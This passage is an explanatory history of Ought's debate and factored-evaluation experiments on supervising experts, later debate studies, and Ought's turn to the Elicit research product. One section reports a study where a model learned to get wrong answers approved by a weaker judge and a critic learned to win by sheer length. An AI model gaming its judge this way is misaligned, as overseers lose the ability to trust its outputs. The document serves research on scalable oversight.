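Ought's judges were at a disadvantage only because they had not seen the text; they could reason as well as the experts. By 2024 other researchers had found that debates between language models helped judges who lacked a text, though generally not judges who had the same information as the debaters but were less capable. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), Elicit tested debate again with less capable judges, this time training them to judge.

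Elicit used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. It kept the right option and whichever wrong one another model found most plausible. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for one option each over three turns. The judges were the weaker models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which Elicit had trained on 500 debates along with the right answers. For comparison, it trained the same two models on the same questions and answers without the debates. It then tested all of them on 1,000 questions:

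| Judge | Accuracy without debates | With GPT-4o debates | With GPT-4o debates, best of four replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 73.15% | 75.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.25% | 79.75% |

For the last column, GPT-4o wrote four replies at each turn, and another copy of GPT-4o chose the best one. Once the judge had trained on debates, they raised its accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points, which Elicit itself considered rather small. Without that training, a GPT-3.5 judge never beat the comparison model, whichever model was debating.

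The need for training limits what can be concluded about Ought's original problem. Elicit could train its judges because it had 500 correct answers, which nobody has for open-ended questions. Elicit did not test whether a judge trained on exam questions could also judge questions without an answer key. One reader of the post also wanted evidence that the judge checks the debaters' facts, such as whether their sources exist and support the point.

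Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic can help a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it, acting as the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with letting the solver defend its solution unopposed. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings the critic made no difference.

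The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and where the judge tested its objections. In one of the failed pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge, working without a critic, had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts they reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also note that some of the gains in earlier debates about hidden texts seem to come from debaters finding the relevant passage, not from better checking. The same may be true of the Pitchfork game, where an honest expert could give the judge the right quote.

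When a judge's choices serve as rewards, the model in training also learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker, fixed model. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to get wrong answers approved, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained on the known right answers.

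The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. Ought set its 650-character limit to keep judges from reading the text, but the limit would also have stopped a malicious expert from winning by length alone.

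In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used human judges again and also tested ensembling. They recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For people who judged alone, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of right choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one side did not improve accuracy.

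When several people voted separately, with more weight given to confident people, the share of correct choices rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. With weaker AI models as judges, voting brought no significant gain, and making three copies of one model reach a consensus made them less accurate. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Copies of one model probably share many of their mistakes, so a vote among them removes fewer errors than a vote among people. Even with weighted voting, the human groups chose the false statement about one time in three, far too often for the high-stakes uses Ought had in mind.

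## Checking an argument one step at a time

In the Pitchfork games of 2019, judges had to think of good questions, and each question could lead to six more. For its next experiment, Ought instead had experts write a complete argument in advance, and each judge rated one step without seeing the review or the other steps. All the participants were again people. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, described the goal as learning whether IDA, debate and related approaches are viable.

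### How the experts built an argument

For each trial, Ought picked a random movie review by the American film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and made a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Ought later used the expert's opinion as the right answer.

One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience although China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

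- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The expert put supporting quotes from the review under each subclaim. Ought calls this structure a claim tree, and the claim at the top is the root claim.

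Another expert, who had also read the review, then added rebuttal quotes meant to undermine each step. A rebuttal could show that the review didn't support a claim, or that a quote meant something else in context. True claims got rebuttals too, so a judge couldn't treat a rebuttal as a sign that something was wrong. The expert who built the tree had to support the root claim even if it was false. The malicious expert in the Pitchfork game had roughly the same job.

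The tree about the banned film has five steps. In four of them, a judge saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and rated how likely the subclaim was to be true, from 0% to 100%. In the fifth, a judge saw the root claim, the four subclaims and the rebuttals, and rated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Judges saw only a small amount of text and explained each rating in writing. The judge of a root claim, for example, saw at most 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while a review might run to 5,000 characters.

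Ought made three versions of each tree to see whether splitting the argument further helped. The depth-0 version contained only the root claim. The depth-1 version had quotes directly under the root claim, so there was one step to judge. The depth-2 version had subclaims between the root claim and the quotes, as in the example, and averaged 4.2 steps.

### From ratings to a verdict

At least four people rated each step, and Ought needed a rule for turning their ratings into a verdict on the tree. The rule has two parameters, a percentile *n* and a threshold *t*. Suppose a step has *m* ratings, sorted from lowest to highest. The *n*-th percentile is the value at

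position = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *n*/100

in the sorted list, with fractions falling proportionally between neighbours. Take the ratings 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and the 25th percentile. The position is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, which is three quarters of the way from the lowest rating to the next one, so the result is 17.5%.

Call this value *Q*₁ for the first step, *Q*₂ for the next, and so on up to *Q*ₖ. A step is valid if its value is above the threshold, and Ought classified the root claim as true only if every step was valid:

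min(*Q*₁, *Q*₂, …, *Q*ₖ) > *t*

With a threshold of 50%, a tree whose steps score 90%, 85%, 80% and 45% fails because the last step is below the threshold. Ought called this a weakest-link rule. It suits arguments whose conclusion depends on every step, and it lets a judge reject a false claim after finding one bad step, without knowing anything about the others.

The rule can reject true claims even when judges are usually right. Suppose a tree has four sound steps, and each passes with probability 0.9. If the judges' mistakes are independent, all four pass with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so the rule rejects about a third of such arguments.

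In another respect the rule is lenient, because it ignores how small doubts accumulate. If four steps are each rated at 60%, they all clear a threshold of 50% and the tree passes. But if each step has a 60% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four hold only 13% of the time. The root claim might be true for some other reason, but the argument has hardly shown it. Multiplying the ratings would capture the accumulated doubt, though it would reject even more true claims when judges rate sound steps too low.

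### What the judges could tell

Ought built 51 trees but analysed 49, leaving out two that did not have four judgments for every step. Of the 49 root claims, 24 were true and 25 false. The judges made 2,722 judgments, of which 826 were at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2.

At depth 0, where judges saw only the claim, they did no better than guessing. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose "true" or "false", they got 20 of the 51 claims right. Ought needed this baseline because if judges could have guessed the answer from the claim alone, the arguments would have looked more useful than they were.

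Ought measured success in three ways. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accept, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It cared most about precision, so for each depth it looked for the percentile and threshold with the highest recall among those with precision above 80%:

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
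|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, which can inflate precision. At depth 0, judges who knew nothing reached perfect precision because, under one setting, they accepted only two claims, both of which happened to be true. The depth-2 result is harder to attribute to chance. If Ought had fixed that setting in advance, chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 10 true claims to 1 false one less than once in 500 tries. But Ought picked the setting from a great many, so the real probability is higher, and nobody can say by how much without new data.

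Other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision at depth 2 fell to 0.60, with a recall of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, with a recall of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.55. Rejecting all 49 claims would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

Raising the threshold from 23% to 29% while keeping the 1st percentile was less damaging, leaving precision at 0.90 and accuracy at 0.67. The low percentile seems to have mattered most. Each step received seven or eight judgments on average, and the 1st percentile of eight ratings lies only 7% of the way from the lowest to the second-lowest. In effect, a single low rating could reject a step, and with it the whole tree. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, so a claim survived only if practically none of them was very low.

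This is almost the opposite of the majority vote that Ought had hoped would smooth out occasional mistakes. It probably worked better because the judges were too trusting. For most steps the average rating was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false. When most people lean towards "true", the few objections are more informative than the average rating.

But a veto becomes more likely as more people rate a step, because any one of them might rate it very low by mistake or on a whim. Ought didn't keep the number of judgments per step constant, so some trees had more chances to fail than others.

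Ought concluded more modestly that judges can find implausible steps in some arguments for false claims. When Ought took the 25th percentile of each step's ratings, 9 trees with false root claims and one with a true root claim had a step below 25%. Rejecting those ten trees would have caught 9 of the 25 false claims and wrongly rejected one true claim. The other 16 false claims would have passed, so this is far from reliable supervision.

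Some of Ought's figures are slightly inconsistent. The results for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the stated precision and accuracy imply eight false positives (false claims that the judges accepted), but Ought's error analysis lists nine. With nine, precision would be 0.57. These differences are too small to change any conclusion.

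### Depth 2 against depth 1

Ought also wanted results to keep improving as people split the work further, but the experiment found very little improvement. In the best setting for each depth, the depth-2 judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than the depth-1 judges, but needed 1,552 judgments instead of 344. Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

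The design of the comparison even favoured depth 2. Ought had told the experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Judges of root claims could also see up to 600 characters at depth 2, compared with 400 at depth 1, though some of the extra characters were uninformative template text.

Ought acknowledged other weaknesses. The experts who made the claims were its own employees, knew what the experiment was for, and also wrote the arguments for their own claims. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so some had context they weren't supposed to have. Ought asked them to report this, excluded the judgments of those who did, and made sure that nobody saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree.

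Ought raised the possibility that the depths were too close together to reveal a difference. This is a fair point, because the reviews were short and the claims needed little inference. But it means the experiment tested whether judges can evaluate small steps at all, and did not settle whether adding more steps helps.

### How false claims got through

Ought looked closely at the nine false positives and twelve false negatives (true claims that the judges rejected) that occurred with the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold.

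One false claim, again simplified, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with the quotes "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only these lines will reasonably think the activists are teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which is clear from remarks scattered through the full review, such as a mention that one member of the group is a college graduate.

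Ought described claims of this kind as more than 60% likely to be true given the quotes alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The rebutting expert has to show that the claim is unlikely with a quote of at most 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but sometimes the relevant context is spread over the entire review.

A judge who answers 60% here has correctly answered the question on the screen. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because they would all see the same misleading evidence. A better rebuttal could have given them the information they lack.

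Irony and ambiguity of this sort contributed to three of the nine false positives. A tree could fail for several reasons, and in eight cases judges overlooked missing evidence, while in eight, individual steps were too complex. The claim about the banned film had both of these problems. The reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people, but none of the four subclaims connects that pleasure to the film's political statement. The subclaims mention politics so often that the missing evidence is easy to overlook.

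The rebutting expert could see the gap but had no way to point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and the review had no sentence the expert could quote to show what the argument left out. Ought wanted to allow future rebuttals to be claims, with supporting quotes and rebuttals of their own. The expert could then have written that the reviewer admires the art but not the politics. That would probably have helped, but Ought had not tested it or any of its other remedies.

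### How true claims failed

Indirect evidence was the most common cause of false negatives, contributing to six of the twelve. Ought's example is a review that praises a film without saying that it is good. The reviewer describes Ruth, a decent woman who quietly puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck that spews smoke in front of her in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book.

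Anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, but a quote about the truck or the book is almost no evidence of that. An expert arguing that the review is positive has to pick a few short quotes, and each one leaves the judge with good reason to doubt the claim. Splitting the review into quotes removes the evidence, which lies in how the details add up.

The people who prepared the material made mistakes in the claims, subclaims or choice of quotes, which contributed to eight of the twelve false negatives. Ought also decided afterwards that five of the rejected "true" claims were not clearly true, and that three of the accepted "false" claims were not necessarily false. Some of the errors attributed to judges may therefore be errors in how the claims were labeled.

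Ought proposed using deeper trees to handle indirect evidence, since they would leave room to discuss how a paragraph works as a whole. It expected a depth-5 tree to be reliable for a larger set of claims than a depth-2 tree. But the weakest-link rule is much harder to satisfy in larger trees. If every claim rests on three subclaims, a depth-2 tree has 4 steps, a depth-3 tree has 13, and a depth-5 tree has 121. If judges pass each sound step with probability 0.9, a sound depth-5 argument would pass about three times in a million. To match the four-step tree's 0.66, judges would have to pass sound steps 99.7% of the time. The judges in this experiment disagreed widely about the same step, so a deeper tree would have needed a different rule or far more consistent judges.

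### Judges who see the whole exchange

Debate deals with large trees by checking only one path through them, as Ought's Most Interesting Branch game did. The judge reads everything the two debaters say.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the method with counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many lie in each half, and answers 95 below 500 and 75 above. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the upper half has only 73, so he disputes her count for that half. Alice then has to split the upper half, Bob again picks the part that is wrong, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do some addition and check one number, instead of checking a thousand.

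A single path through a depth-5 claim tree has 5 steps, while the whole tree has 121. Ought's judges together rated every step, but no judge saw how the steps connected. A debate judge sees all the steps on one path and relies on the opponent to have chosen the path where the argument is weakest. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

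Debate would probably have helped with the claim about the banned film. The opponent could have pointed out the gap in plain words, and the judge would have seen that objection next to the root claim. A debate judge also only has to choose between two answers. Ought's judges had to put a number on a single step with nothing to compare it to, which may be part of why their numbers varied so much.

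Letting judges see the whole argument has drawbacks too. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates OpenAI ran between people in the second half of 2019, partly on tricky physics questions. In free-form exchanges, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of the argument, and judges lost track of which objections still stood. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right answer.

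OpenAI therefore moved part of the way towards Ought's approach. Under the new rules, the debaters picked one disputed objection and argued about it in a new round, repeating this until the dispute was narrow. The judge decided the whole debate on the final round and read the earlier ones only as far as necessary to understand it. The debaters could also object to the overall structure of an argument, which Ought's rebutting experts could not do. The debaters had a similar problem with short texts, however, because it was hard to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, and a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant something else.

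Following one path through an argument works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument in which almost every step is correct and neither debater can find the flawed one.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) returned to hidden texts, using free-form debates between people who could quote from a text that the judge had only limited access to. The judge could question the debaters and gave probabilities, as Ought's judges did. The judges were able to work out the truth from these debates, which suggests that the hidden text alone does not explain why Ought's judges failed, though the two experiments used different questions and different judges. Judges gave probabilities so that they could report low confidence when they learned little from a debate. This protects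 against a dishonest debater only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims they rate at 70% turn out to be true. Ought's judges were not well calibrated, since they tended to believe false claims.

Ought hoped eventually to show that accuracy rises with depth, and to evaluate claims about whole collections of books, but it ended its experiments with human participants before doing either. Wei Dai later asked in a comment on Evans's post whether this had been the last update, because the results "do not seem very conclusive" and nothing further had appeared.

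## Why Ought stopped the experiments and built a product

Dai left his comment about three years after the report appeared, and nobody replied. He also asked what the silence since the report implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition. Ought (2020) had already addressed whether the January 2020 report was the last one, writing in October of that year that it had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. The experiments were already over when the report came out with its list of improvements for future tests.

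Ought had not warned its readers of this change. In October 2019, it was hiring a head of engineering and building Mosaic2, an app for running many kinds of question-and-answer experiments, including debate. It was also testing whether language models could split questions into smaller ones without human help, and reported 30% accuracy on a collection of complex questions about facts on the web.

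Ought probably didn't stop the experiments for lack of money. During 2020 it announced $3.8 million in new donations, including almost $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from Christiano. At its 2019 rate of spending, that would have paid for several more years of experiments. Ought described itself in the announcement as an "unusual research-product hybrid organization", so donors knew it was no longer only a research lab, although it also said that its current work was mostly with human experts.

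### The reasons Ought gave

Ought gave its fullest explanation two and a half years later, in its public question-and-answer thread of August 2022. Someone asked why it thought its approach was better than working directly on alignment. Ought replied that in the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or would have worked on a simpler task. The findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and Ought doubted they would hold up in real use.

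In the movie-review experiments, judges rejected some true claims whose evidence no short quote could convey. This might be a limit of factored evaluation, or it might only reflect how Roger Ebert wrote. A product narrows the choice of task because its users bring their own questions.

Ought also had reasons to build a product apart from the failed experiments. Alignment research has to get from theory to working systems at some point, and Ought thought some groups should develop both together, especially if powerful AI is close. Ought's agenda also needed people who care about good reasoning and want to apply it to hard problems, and a product would attract them. Ought doubted that it would have built a product if it had been working on a different problem, such as how to get a model to report everything it knows. The team also liked building things.

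This explains why Ought preferred a product by 2022, but not why it chose forecasting in 2020. Ought listed forecasting questions, SAT questions and movie reviews among the tasks it had not known how to choose between. It didn't say the results had lowered its confidence in factored cognition, which it still expected to scale to journalism, policy work and much else. But the results probably played a part in its decision to stop the experiments, because Ought would have had a strong reason to try depth 3 if depth-2 trees had clearly beaten depth-1 trees.

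The end of the experiments is only weak evidence on Dai's harder question, because Ought had been looking for a result that could support a case for safety and had not designed a test whose failure would rule out factored cognition. The episode does show how hard the idea is to test with people. When another participant in the thread asked whether anyone was still researching it, Ought named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. All of them could use language models as the workers, which Ought could not do in 2018.

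### Turning beliefs into probabilities

Elicit began as a tool for forecasters, though most people know it for finding and summarising academic papers. Ought's *Introducing Elicit*, a post on the forecasting website Metaculus, presented it as a way to convert beliefs into probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster is predicting how many people will attend a conference. They enter a 10% chance of fewer than 200 people and a 60% chance of 200 to 400. Elicit fits a curve to these statements and shows what they imply, including a 30% chance of more than 400. If that looks too high, the forecaster changes a number and checks again. They can enter percentiles instead of ranges, and Elicit also accepts ranges that overlap or contradict each other. On Metaculus, it could mix in the other users' combined forecast and submit the result.

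By late July 2020 two staff members, Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland, were using Elicit to answer other people's questions, spending up to an hour on each. One person asked when OpenAI's service for programmers would reach $100 million in total revenue, assuming it eventually would. The reply split this into several smaller questions and gave a median date of 17 April 2022. Ought called the project an extension of its earlier work on delegating reasoning, but the link is loose because one person asked the smaller questions, answered them and saw the whole problem, an arrangement Ought had considered too easy a test in 2018.

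Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* makes the case for the new direction. Ought dates the essay 9 October 2020, so the November date in LessWrong's index is probably that of a repost. Judgmental forecasts rely on people's beliefs about how the world works, because past data is missing or no longer applies. Ought wanted to support work like Alex Beal's forecast of whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its ruling on abortion rights, if President Trump nominated a new justice. Beal split the question up and based the probabilities on beliefs about Trump and the Court. Ought had no plans to support forecasting like Google's, in which algorithms predict the company's advertising revenue in 30-second steps.

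Ought considered forecasts important because many decisions depend on them. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising, for example, needs to predict how much it would earn with and without it. Forecasting also had the same training problem as the advice on eye surgery, since a model gets no feedback on a forecast about 2030 for years. Ought thought that exceeding human performance would probably require unproven methods such as factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, and called forecasting "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking".

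In 2020, though, people still did nearly all the thinking. Elicit stored their notes, fitted the curves and kept each version of a forecast. Once the answer was known, forecasters could check whether they had missed a consideration or given one too much weight. Ought hoped that Elicit would learn from the reasoning people entered until it could suggest a breakdown of a question for the user to accept or reject. Users would then be able to check parts of its reasoning even when they could not judge the whole.

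That plan depended on people writing their reasoning down. Ought worked with LessWrong to let authors embed questions in their posts, where readers could enter probabilities. One reader objected that this gave Ought only probabilities, when it wanted the arguments behind them. Ought answered that other forecasters could reuse the predictions, and that readers might use the feature to break arguments down. It also admitted that the project was mostly a quick experiment that both teams were excited about.

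Short-term forecasts were easier to evaluate than movie reviews because, once a question closes, everyone can see how good the forecast was without an expert deciding the right answer. Ought could have compared forecasts that people made with and without Elicit, but the October essay reports no such comparison.

### From forecasts to papers

Ought's second forecasting project, Ergo, was a library for the programming language Python that combined people's judgments with statistical models. While building it, Ought found that for many questions, people lacked the research and reasoning needed for a good forecast, and better forecasting software wouldn't solve that. Ought stopped working on Ergo to concentrate on research and reasoning, and left the code free for anyone to use.

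With OpenAI's GPT-3, Ought could automate some of the research. In *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, posted on 16 December 2020, jungofthewon (2020) invited LessWrong readers to test features that Ought was adding for forecasters. A user could create an "action" without programming by giving GPT-3 a few examples, and Elicit would then apply it to thousands of publications or datasets. Existing actions found think tank reports, relevant datasets, and questions on forecasting sites. Another broke a vague query into more concrete subquestions, as the person at the top of a tree had done in Mosaic.

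The research assistant therefore started as help with the early steps of a forecast, and in 2021 that help became the product. By April 2022 Ought had spent about seven months on a literature-review workflow, which runs a chain of small language-model tasks over academic papers. Ought's *Elicit* gives three reasons for starting with literature reviews: researchers have well-developed methods for combining the findings of many studies, they have to know what others have found before they can add to it, and they wanted help with this work most. Ought also thought professional researchers would be suitable first users because they care about careful and correct reasoning.

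Literature review also gives faster feedback. Anyone can compare a one-sentence summary with its abstract the same day, whereas a long-range forecast may take decades to check. But literature review moved Ought away from its original questions, such as whether someone should have eye surgery. The answer to that question isn't in any document, while a study's findings are in its abstract.

### Early users

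In April 2022 Ought reported that more than 1,500 people used Elicit each month, and more than 150 of them used it on more than five days. Sixty per cent of each month's users had used it in an earlier month. In a February survey, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit disappeared, while technology companies try to reach 40%. At least 8% of users had ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community around LessWrong.

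These are signs that people liked the product. The survey covered only people who chose to answer, and those who had given up on Elicit were probably less likely to. Respondents rated Elicit 7.8 out of 10 for finding papers and 7.1 for defining research questions, the two tasks they most wanted help with. They found it less helpful for understanding the papers' contents. Ought called Elicit's effect so far on how well the world reasons "understandably small".

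By August, about 10,000 people used Elicit each month and more than 45,000 had tried it. All the growth had come through word of mouth. Users said it saved them one or two hours a week. One person in the thread doubted that a good demonstration proved much, and asked how Ought could test whether Elicit was useful to researchers. Ought pointed to the usage figures and said it would probably run a more formal evaluation at some point, such as a randomised controlled trial.

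Ought also described how a product could divert research from its goals. An impressive research result may be of no use to customers, and building the features customers most want may yield no new insight into alignment. Sometimes the best fix for a product problem is a bigger model. Ought thought it was managing these tensions well, but expected good choices to be harder "if we were a for-profit". Most of its staff were working for a for-profit company thirteen months later.

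### From charity to company

The new company, Elicit, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its purpose is close to Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning with machine learning. The board members who approved the sale in September 2023 were Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Ought said that none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company and that they had advice from non-profit lawyers and an independent valuation of the intellectual property.

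The board explained that a company could raise money and grow, and that Ought would benefit financially from its shares in Elicit. It did not discuss the previous year's worry. The arrangement gives the charity a reason to want commercial growth, because Ought made resuming its own work depend on Elicit's profits. Venture-backed companies usually put their income into growth for many years before they pay shareholders, so Ought may stay dormant for a long time.

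Elicit began with $9 million from investors led by Fifty Years, a fund that invests in science-based companies, with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, among the individual investors. It then raised $22 million at a $100 million valuation, in a round led by Spark Capital and Footwork that Elicit dates to February 2025. It planned to use the money to expand beyond academic research and become the standard tool for evidence-based decisions. Elicit's *Shape the future of research*, a recruitment page from early 2026, mentions "over $30 million in venture capital", which matches the two rounds, and millions of dollars a year from subscriptions.

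By the company's own count, Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users by the time of the sale and more than 400,000 by the 2025 funding round. In autumn 2026, Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* claimed that more than 5 million researchers trusted it. That figure probably counts everyone who has ever signed up, so it isn't comparable to the monthly figures.

Elicit's customers have changed as it has grown. In 2023 it mentioned users at Harvard, MIT, Genentech, Novartis and OpenAI. Its 2025 examples were MicroGenDX, which uses Elicit to find studies in its specialty, and the German consulting firm VDI/VDE, which advises governments and companies. The 2026 website is aimed at policymakers and makers of drugs, medical devices and consumer goods. Elicit also has heads of sales and government partnerships. The jobs website TrueUp estimated in mid-2026 that Elicit had about 50 employees,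 five times as many as Ought had in August 2022.

In 2022 Ought was collecting donations from individual researchers. It thought it might later sell a spin-off product, such as a service for running Elicit on an organisation's own documents. Elicit now lets other companies' software use its search, and it has an agent that reads uploaded documents alongside published papers. With a feature called Routines, the agent also looks for new evidence and updates earlier work.

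### Safety work that pays

In 2024 Elicit's staff published an argument for why a company like theirs can make AI safer. They proposed the "alignment windfall" as the opposite of the "alignment tax", the field's common term for the extra cost of building a system that is safe as well as useful. An alignment windfall is spending that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months.

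On this argument, companies take whatever profitable opportunities they can see. Startups in particular change direction from month to month, so few of them will pay an alignment tax, but they will readily collect a windfall if they know about it. Governments can add to the windfalls by regulating unsafe products, and customers by caring about safety, as Volvo's customers did. Researchers can find new windfalls and tell companies about them.

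Elicit gives factored cognition as an example of a safety method that also helps its business. Its customers stake their reputations on what they write, so an answer that merely sounds plausible is of little use to them. Breaking research into steps that people can check is meant to make answers more reliable and the system easier to oversee. Elicit said it therefore had no separate group working on reliability, because "Trustworthiness is our value proposition". It argued that if it succeeded, others would copy the method out of self-interest. Ought had made the same argument in 2022, when it hoped Elicit would prove that a safer approach could also be competitive.

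The weakness is that customers reward the qualities they notice. A researcher will notice a summary that contradicts its source, but may never learn that Elicit left out an important paper. Another of the 2024 examples shows how much apparent quality can differ from actual quality. Training on human feedback turned GPT-4 from a model whose answers included assassination as a way to slow AI progress into one that OpenAI could sell. But Ought's original complaint was that models trained on human approval learn to give answers that seem good. Elicit's staff conceded in a footnote that this training was far from a complete solution.

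Market pressure could also turn against factored cognition. The 3-to-12-month limit in the definition means that a windfall can disappear when a competitor finds something better. If a single large model trained end to end gave more accurate answers, customers would have little reason to pay for small, checkable steps, and on the argument's view of companies, Elicit would follow its customers. Elicit would have to show that its steps produce better answers, or that customers value being able to check them.

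Elicit now competes on measured results. Prasad (2026), in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions for which experts have listed the relevant papers. Elicit found 60.3% of those papers in its first 50 results, compared with 40.3% for the best of four general web search services. Prasad, who works at Elicit, limited the other services to academic sources so that other web pages would not lower their scores. The company also advertises its agent's top score on its own benchmark of drug development decisions. Elicit uses these numbers to win customers, so it has a strong reason to raise them by whatever method works. This does not mean that it trains on them, and a careful company would measure its results anyway.

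Another objection is that a good research assistant also speeds up research on making AI more powerful. In the 2022 thread, someone asked whether Ought thought faster technological progress was good in general, or expected Elicit not to speed up AI research much. Ought did not answer, but it did respond to a related worry about misuse. It said that it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit, and that it wanted AI to become more helpful for good reasoning than for persuasion or military robots. The questioner replied that good reasoning is about as general a purpose as a tool can have, and that planning military robots requires it too.

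There was some evidence for the concern. In 2022 a LessWrong user reported that Elicit was much more useful for reading about machine learning in general than about alignment, since much of the alignment work appears on forums that Elicit did not search. The current product probably has little effect on AI progress, because finding papers is only a minor part of building a new model and most of the industries Elicit sells to are outside AI. But if Elicit succeeded in automating research more broadly, as Ought intended, it would be as useful to the people building more powerful AI as to anyone else.

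## How Elicit divides a research question into tasks

In Ought's early experiments, people decided how to split a question. In 2019, Ought also tried having a language model do this. In two projects led by William Saunders, Ought finetuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on questions that people had already split up.

One project used Complex Web Questions, a public collection of questions that each require several facts. One of them asks which role in *Finding Nemo* belongs to the actress who played Martha Alston. GPT-2 generated subquestions, such as who played Martha Alston, and the system sent them to Google and combined the answers. It got about 30% of the questions right. Ought gave no figure for sending Google the whole question, so we can't tell from this result whether splitting helped.

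The other project used estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. The example solution divides the frog's volume by the volume of one of its cells. GPT-2 could learn to break questions down this way only from rigidly formatted examples, which listed the question, a restatement of it as a quantity, the quantities needed, and the formula that combines them. On questions held back from training, its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. The test is strict because other steps can work just as well, such as starting from the frog's weight and the number of cells in a gram.

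Ought also estimated how much data it would need to do better. Earlier research had found that each time a model's error is halved, the training data must grow by the same factor, *k*. If *k* is 5, cutting the error to an eighth takes 5³ = 125 times as many examples. Ought measured *k* for several ways of writing the estimation questions, which helped it settle on the rigid format. It called the two projects weak initial evidence that finetuning models to split questions might be promising.

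When Ought built Elicit's literature workflow two years later, it used language models for the pieces and left the splitting to its engineers.

### One question through the workflow

Suppose someone asks Elicit, "Do iron supplements help or harm me?" Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022) describes what would have happened on 25 April 2022:

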